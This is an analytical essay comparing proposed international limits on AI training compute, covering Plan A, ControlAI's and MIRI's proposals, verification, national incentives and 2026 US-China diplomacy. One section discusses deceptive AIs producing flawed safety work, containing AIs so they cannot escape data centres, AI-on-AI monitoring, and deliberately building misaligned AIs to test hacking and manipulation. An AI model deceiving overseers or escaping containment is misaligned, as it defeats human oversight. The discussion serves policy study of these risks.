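ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project instead assumes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready when it comes. In the project's scenario, the slowdown delays superintelligence from 2030 to around 2040.

Plan A, as Hamamoto (2026) describes it in *What Is AI 2040?*, begins with a complete stop to training. In 2029 the United States proposes cooperation and China accepts. The owners of large data centres declare their chips, and both countries pause all new training runs while existing models stay in use. Most other countries sign up before 2030, and the members become known as the Consortium. Research restarts in 2030, almost all of it open to public view. AI matches top human experts in every field by 2035, and the Consortium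 pauses again. In 2040 regulators gradually loosen the requirements, and careful development towards superintelligence begins.

The ceiling keeps rising between the two pauses. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not listed as an author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would raise it at the same rate and at the same time. Private companies would still train the models, in monitored data centres, and people everywhere could use them. His later essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that all companies would face the same compute ceiling and would have to publish their research, so any company with enough compute could catch up with the leader. The scenario's authors expect about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035.

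The plan steers progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms. Hamamoto explains that governments can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked. The Consortium therefore tries to slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency, A in the formula C = E / A, so that the compute limit C can rise nearly in step with E, the effective compute judged safe. This makes the ceiling easier to manage, because two governments can count chips much more reliably than they can measure algorithmic progress.

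It also means much more hardware, with world compute reaching 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, warned in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that if the deal broke down, countries might resume the race with 10 to 100 times the compute they had at the start. AI would then advance even faster than if they had never paused. He therefore wants the data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if it collapses. Without that safeguard, every rise in the ceiling would make a breakdown more dangerous.

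#### Why the ceiling rises before the science is ready

Under ControlAI's proposal, governments might relax the limits after scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence. Plan A raises the limit earlier because it relies on stronger AI to do much of the safety research. Kokotajlo thinks humans working alone probably couldn't solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want, in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people do, could solve it in a few years.

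This is the most important disagreement between the two plans, and it depends on whether people can trust the AIs doing the research. A deceptive AI might produce flawed safety work that looks sound. Alexander acknowledges this "bootstraps problem" and answers that the early stages would rely mainly on control for safety, which means keeping AIs where they cannot escape, whatever their goals. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

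The limits of control also explain why the plan pauses at a ceiling below superintelligence. Researchers would deliberately create some misaligned AIs under tight security and observe how well they could hack systems or manipulate people. They would then check that AIs with those abilities could not break out of the data centres. Alexander thinks such measures can work for AIs at the level of top human experts but would fail against superintelligence. None of the other schemes ties a limit so closely to what a particular safety method can handle. ControlAI's Commission could do the same by permitting an increase only when testers had shown that containment would hold against the stronger models.

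The Consortium must meet a higher standard of evidence to go beyond expert level. Alexander says governments should be "very certain" that the AIs are fully aligned before handing them any final authority, and that even then the AIs should not race to superintelligence. He treats the 2040 date as a convenience of the story, and would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment stayed unsolved.

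Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A and 25% in an all-out race, according to Hamamoto. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than racing. The figures are best read as his rough estimate of how much the extra years from a slower climb would help.

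#### Who decides

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing, but there is no single global regulator. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes at length the scenario's account of a 2031 dispute that tests this arrangement. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills while in use. This would undermine safety cases that depend on studying a model before release. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. More generally, countries ban a training practice when most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe.

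The critic objects that this is not a decision procedure. An agreement is supposed to narrow what the parties have to fight over, but here the stronger side can still get its way by making threats, and there is little reason to think the resulting decisions would be wise. The critic doubts that a decision procedure would be easy to add, because a tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

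One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, and that even a loose deal would improve on the status quo. That is a fair argument for Plan A over no deal. But a ceiling that rises for five years requires repeated joint decisions, each with large economic stakes, so a procedure matters more for it than for a fixed limit. Since no single score captures a model's abilities, two governments could easily disagree about whether a new model exceeded the ceiling.

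### Whether MIRI's agreement has an exit plan

MIRI's agreement has a detailed procedure for changing its limits, but people dispute whether it has a plan for ending the halt. The argument for having such a plan is that international deals rarely last. Alexander points out that the START nuclear arms treaties held for a few decades and lapsed in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI agreement only maintains the halt until it collapses, countries may be back where they started, but with better chips and algorithms. He wants them to use the halt to reach a safer position within a decade or two.

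Scher and colleagues would end their halt once people can develop superintelligence safely, which they think may take decades. As the agreement's tests and research progressed, its technical body could raise the 10^24 FLOP limit in stages, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. Permitting superintelligence would be a fundamental change and would require an amendment.

MIRI's draft also lets a country leave on 12 months' notice, but it allows the other members to use those months to ensure that the departing country can't pursue superintelligence.

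The agreement therefore allows training to resume, but the members would be arguing about whether it could be done "safely". A government that wanted to resume could claim the condition had been met, and its rival could deny it. Plan A is more specific about the conditions, describing what AIs at each stage would have to be unable to do, or what people would have to know about them. It gives much less detail on how two governments would settle a dispute over whether an AI had met the standard.

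A rule for raising a limit also has to specify what happens when the parties cannot agree. Under MIRI's draft, a deadlock leaves the numbers unchanged. Plan A's ceiling would also stay the same, since it rises only if both countries raise it, but a deadlock over a new training method would leave that method lawful until enough countries agreed to ban it. ControlAI's Commission would need a default too. The natural choice would be to keep the limit unchanged, but while algorithms were still improving, a cautious default would lower it automatically until the countries settled their dispute.

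## Whether states could agree on the limits and enforce them

Rules for revising a limit are of little use unless states agree to the limit and can tell whether others are obeying it. Few governments would restrict their own companies based only on a rival's promise, so an agreement would depend heavily on what inspectors can check.

### Checking compliance

Techniques for studying a trained model's inner workings are still too limited for inspectors to determine what it is capable of, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. But the board thinks outsiders can verify some other things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and inference.

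The simplest tool is a chip inventory. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a registry could record most new chips at the factory and follow them from buyer to buyer. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips they found with the records. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US Commerce Department build such a registry from chipmakers' sales data. Some of the groundwork has existed since January 2026, when the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers, and their customers' customers, as part of its rules for selling certain chips to China.

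The registry would have to be almost complete. Suppose the world has 20 million chips as fast as an H100 and 1% of them are unregistered. Running at full speed, those 200,000 chips could perform 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and reach ControlAI's cap of 10^27 FLOP in about two months. A violator would struggle to collect every unregistered chip, but chips sold before the registry began would be a problem.

Companies also rent chips across borders. The White House says the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips it accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A list of chip owners would not have shown this, so data centres would also need to report who uses their chips. The UN board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before granting access.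 The board considers this technically feasible. But a developer that owns its data centre would be checking itself, so an inspector would have to confirm the notification instead.

ControlAI would limit data centres to 10^19 FLOP/s, about the capacity of 10,000 H100s. Companies already run much larger sites, so states would first have to break up or idle facilities that cost billions of dollars. Cheating might then be harder to spot, because a site slightly over the limit would look much like an ordinary data centre from above.

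Counting chips is enough to enforce a limit on the size of data centres. A limit on training runs is harder to enforce because the same chips can train a model one week and run one for customers the next. Researchers are working on several ways to tell these uses apart.

| Method | How it works | State of development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power and network meters | Tamper-detecting devices record electricity use and data traffic, which give clues to the type of work | Research; meters cannot show exactly what the chips computed |
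| Spot checks | Inspectors rerun random pieces of a data centre's declared work and compare the results | Research |
| Checks built into chips | Secure circuits certify what a chip ran without revealing private data | Recent chips have a basic version that is unlikely to withstand every state attacker |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system examines confidential records and reports only whether the operator broke the rules, and inspectors then wipe its memory | Research |

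Spot checks can catch false declarations while covering only a small part of an operator's work. If an operator has falsified a fraction f of its declared work and inspectors rerun n random pieces, their chance of catching at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 1% of the work falsified, 300 checks would catch the operator about 95% of the time. But inspectors can sample only declared work, so spot checks would not detect a hidden data centre.

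The Institute for Progress counts barely 50 people in the world who work on technical AI verification. Experts consulted by the UN board disagreed widely about how hard it would be to develop hardware checks that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

The institute wants government and industry to form a consortium that would build test clusters and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. It also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how to use their chips and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. Because states may want a deal before the verification technology is ready, it recommends that intelligence agencies learn to track foreign compute with satellite images, infrared sensors and supply-chain records.

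Blunt limits are easier to verify with existing tools. States could probably use inspectors and intelligence agencies to verify a halt to large training runs or a cap on data centre size. A limit that permits some training and rises in small steps depends much more on methods that are still being researched. The institute warns that without these methods, "pacing" AI could become "a euphemism for pausing it".

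### Whether states would join and stay

Each country would also have to enforce the limit at home. For a policy hackathon that ControlAI co-hosted, one researcher looked for ways the incentives of officials and companies in China could break the treaty proposed in *A Narrow Path*, and found four doubtful assumptions in the plan.

The plan assumes that national regulators are independent of politics. In China, the researcher argues, regulators face pressure from central and local government and from companies, and may gradually learn to overlook under-reported training runs. The proposed fix is to require regulators to be competent and open to inspection instead of independent. There is a precedent in China's civil nuclear industry, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work alongside Chinese bodies that are part of Party-led ministries.

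That precedent is weaker than it seems because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the agency inspects only facilities that China has volunteered. A compute treaty, by contrast, would have to cover the laboratories that matter most to the state.

Local officials may want to protect a successful AI company because it brings them growth, investment and prestige. During China's air-pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. The researcher recommends strong central supervision for AI too, along with international training and equipment programmes that would let outsiders observe local practice without accusing anyone.

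Companies may also look for loopholes. The plan draws on Western industries in which firms partly police themselves through review boards and compliance departments. The researcher doubts that these would restrain a Chinese AI company, and cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data. Logging training runs and building checks into chips would help if data-centre operators and chipmakers cooperated. The Party committees inside technology companies could press them to cooperate if the Party cared about AI safety.

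The plan depends on governments continuing to believe the treaty serves their interests. China has trouble making advanced chips at scale, so it could lose access to foreign ones by leaving a treaty. Once it can make enough of its own, it will have much less to lose by leaving. The researcher expects this to be the biggest obstacle and wants incentives in place from the start, such as access to chips and markets, senior roles in GUARD and a share of the profits from safe AI. Sanctions would penalize states that stay out or cheat.

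Chips are an awkward reward for joining a treaty that limits compute, because each shipment gives inspectors more to monitor. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that Washington should reject any deal that eases export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. US chips may also be losing their appeal to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the Nvidia H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

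The researcher adds that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China. A US regulator might not be independent either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the US government, cannot license them. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*.

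#### Whether anyone could win

On the problem of national incentives, Miotti told the Future of Life Institute podcast that no country would win a race to a superintelligence that nobody can control, because humanity would lose. A government that believes this has a strong reason to sign an agreement, as long as it can check that its rivals have stopped too.

How far the argument works depends on what the government believes. Let p be its estimate of the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q its estimate of the chance that it would win a race that did not. Compared with keeping the agreement, winning is worth W, losing to a rival costs R, and catastrophe costs L. The government prefers to race if

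(1 − p)(qW − (1 − q)R) > pL

Suppose W and R are both 20 and L is 100. A government that expects an even race (q = 0.5) would gain nothing on average by racing, so any risk of catastrophe would deter it. A government that is 80% sure of winning would race if it thought the risk of catastrophe was below about 11%. Two rivals can each be 80% sure of winning, although at least one must be overconfident.

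The numbers are only illustrative, but American officials do talk as if they expect to win. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Miotti would have to persuade a government with this view that the risk was high or that its lead would not help.

Safety research makes it harder in one respect to keep states in the agreement. As researchers learn to control stronger systems, p falls, and a leading state has more reason to leave. That incentive could therefore be strongest just as raising the limit becomes safe.

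### Whether an adjustable limit helps

A leading state has less to gain by leaving an agreement if the limit can rise. Such an agreement is also easier to sign for a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated and expects the evidence to prove it right. But every review reopens negotiations over the limit. Companies will lobby for the figure that suits them, and each state may suspect that its rival wants an increase because the rival's laboratories are ready to use it.

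Lowering the limits is harder to agree on than raising them. To offset better algorithms, ControlAI's Commission would have to keep asking states to accept lower limits, each of which would forbid training runs that were lawful before.

States have revised agreed limits before, under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

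Parties to the Montreal Protocol have used a procedure called adjustment to change the timetable for phasing out chemicals the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can pass an adjustment, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The adjustment then binds every party without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A compute treaty could use the same two procedures, adjusting the cap by vote and requiring an amendment to cover, say, algorithmic research.

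The dated timetable would also be worth copying. Once the parties had agreed on it, each cut took effect on its set date unless they decided otherwise, so nobody had to persuade them again before each one.

However, the ozone treaty had an advantage that a compute treaty would lack. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, which made each cut easier to accept. The nearest substitute for compute is a better algorithm, but better algorithms make a cap too loose by letting developers train more capable models within it.

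Violations of the ban on CFCs also leave traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again, and the violation slowed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly. No instrument can detect an illegal training run from the other side of the world, and a single run might cause the disaster a compute treaty is meant to prevent.

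The voting rule would be the hardest part to transfer. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let a majority of other states decide how much compute it may use when it regards AI as vital to its security. The veto in MIRI's draft would avoid that problem, but it would also let either country block the repeated cuts.

### The surveillance objection

Enforcement requires governments to know who holds powerful chips. When the AI Futures Project proposed similar rules in Plan A, critics called them an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Docker raised with Miotti the related objection that international institutions with the power to stop everyone on Earth from developing superintelligence would amount to authoritarian control. Miotti replied that nobody is allowed to build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and that such a ban has nothing to do with totalitarianism.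 He accepted that security involves trade-offs.

Alexander gives a fuller reply in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. He compares this to American rules for controlled drugs such as Xanax. Those rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and most people never notice them.

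Chip rules would apply to fewer and larger companies than drug rules do. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, so ordinary laptops and phones don't contain one. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model on linked consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, because linking them is so inefficient.

Alexander concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. It bans the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If production of consumer hardware doubled, governments might have to tax the hardware or require chips that cannot train AI. He also worries that a government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power without the parts that spread it. But he says he knows of no protest against the customer checks of January 2026 from the people who call Plan A dystopian.

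His comparison with drug rules works well as long as dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips. A cap that keeps falling to offset better algorithms would eventually reach small clusters and then single chips, and governments would have to inspect universities, small companies and finally individuals. Limits on algorithmic research would also restrict what people may study and publish, which pharmacy inspections do not. The surveillance objection is therefore fairly weak against the first years of ControlAI's plan, but it becomes stronger the longer the plan relies on lowering the cap.

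### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No state had accepted a binding international limit on training compute by early December 2026, but the United States and China had started talking about AI safety again. Their first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment says that the United States wanted to discuss extreme risks while China wanted export controls lifted.

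Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new dialogue. At a second summit, in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, and *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

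On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that places no obligation on China.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported a plan for basic safety guardrails. Those guardrails could in principle include a compute limit, but Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on the same trip that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). That week his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

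Governments are closer to agreeing on which models deserve scrutiny. South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both single out advanced systems at around 10^26 FLOP, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). The article describes a proposal for an international reference band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, which governments would review as algorithms improved. These reviews would give states practice in revising a shared threshold, though models that reached it would receive closer attention rather than be banned.

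The Asia Society expects the US–China talks to take at least one to two years and to produce technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. It doubts they will produce a single arms-control treaty, partly because neither government has a body with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results.

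In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The Institute for Progress suggests that the US and China use their dialogue to discuss which verification methods they would accept and whether they or a third party would do the audits. The two governments could start these discussions before either agreed to a cap on training compute.
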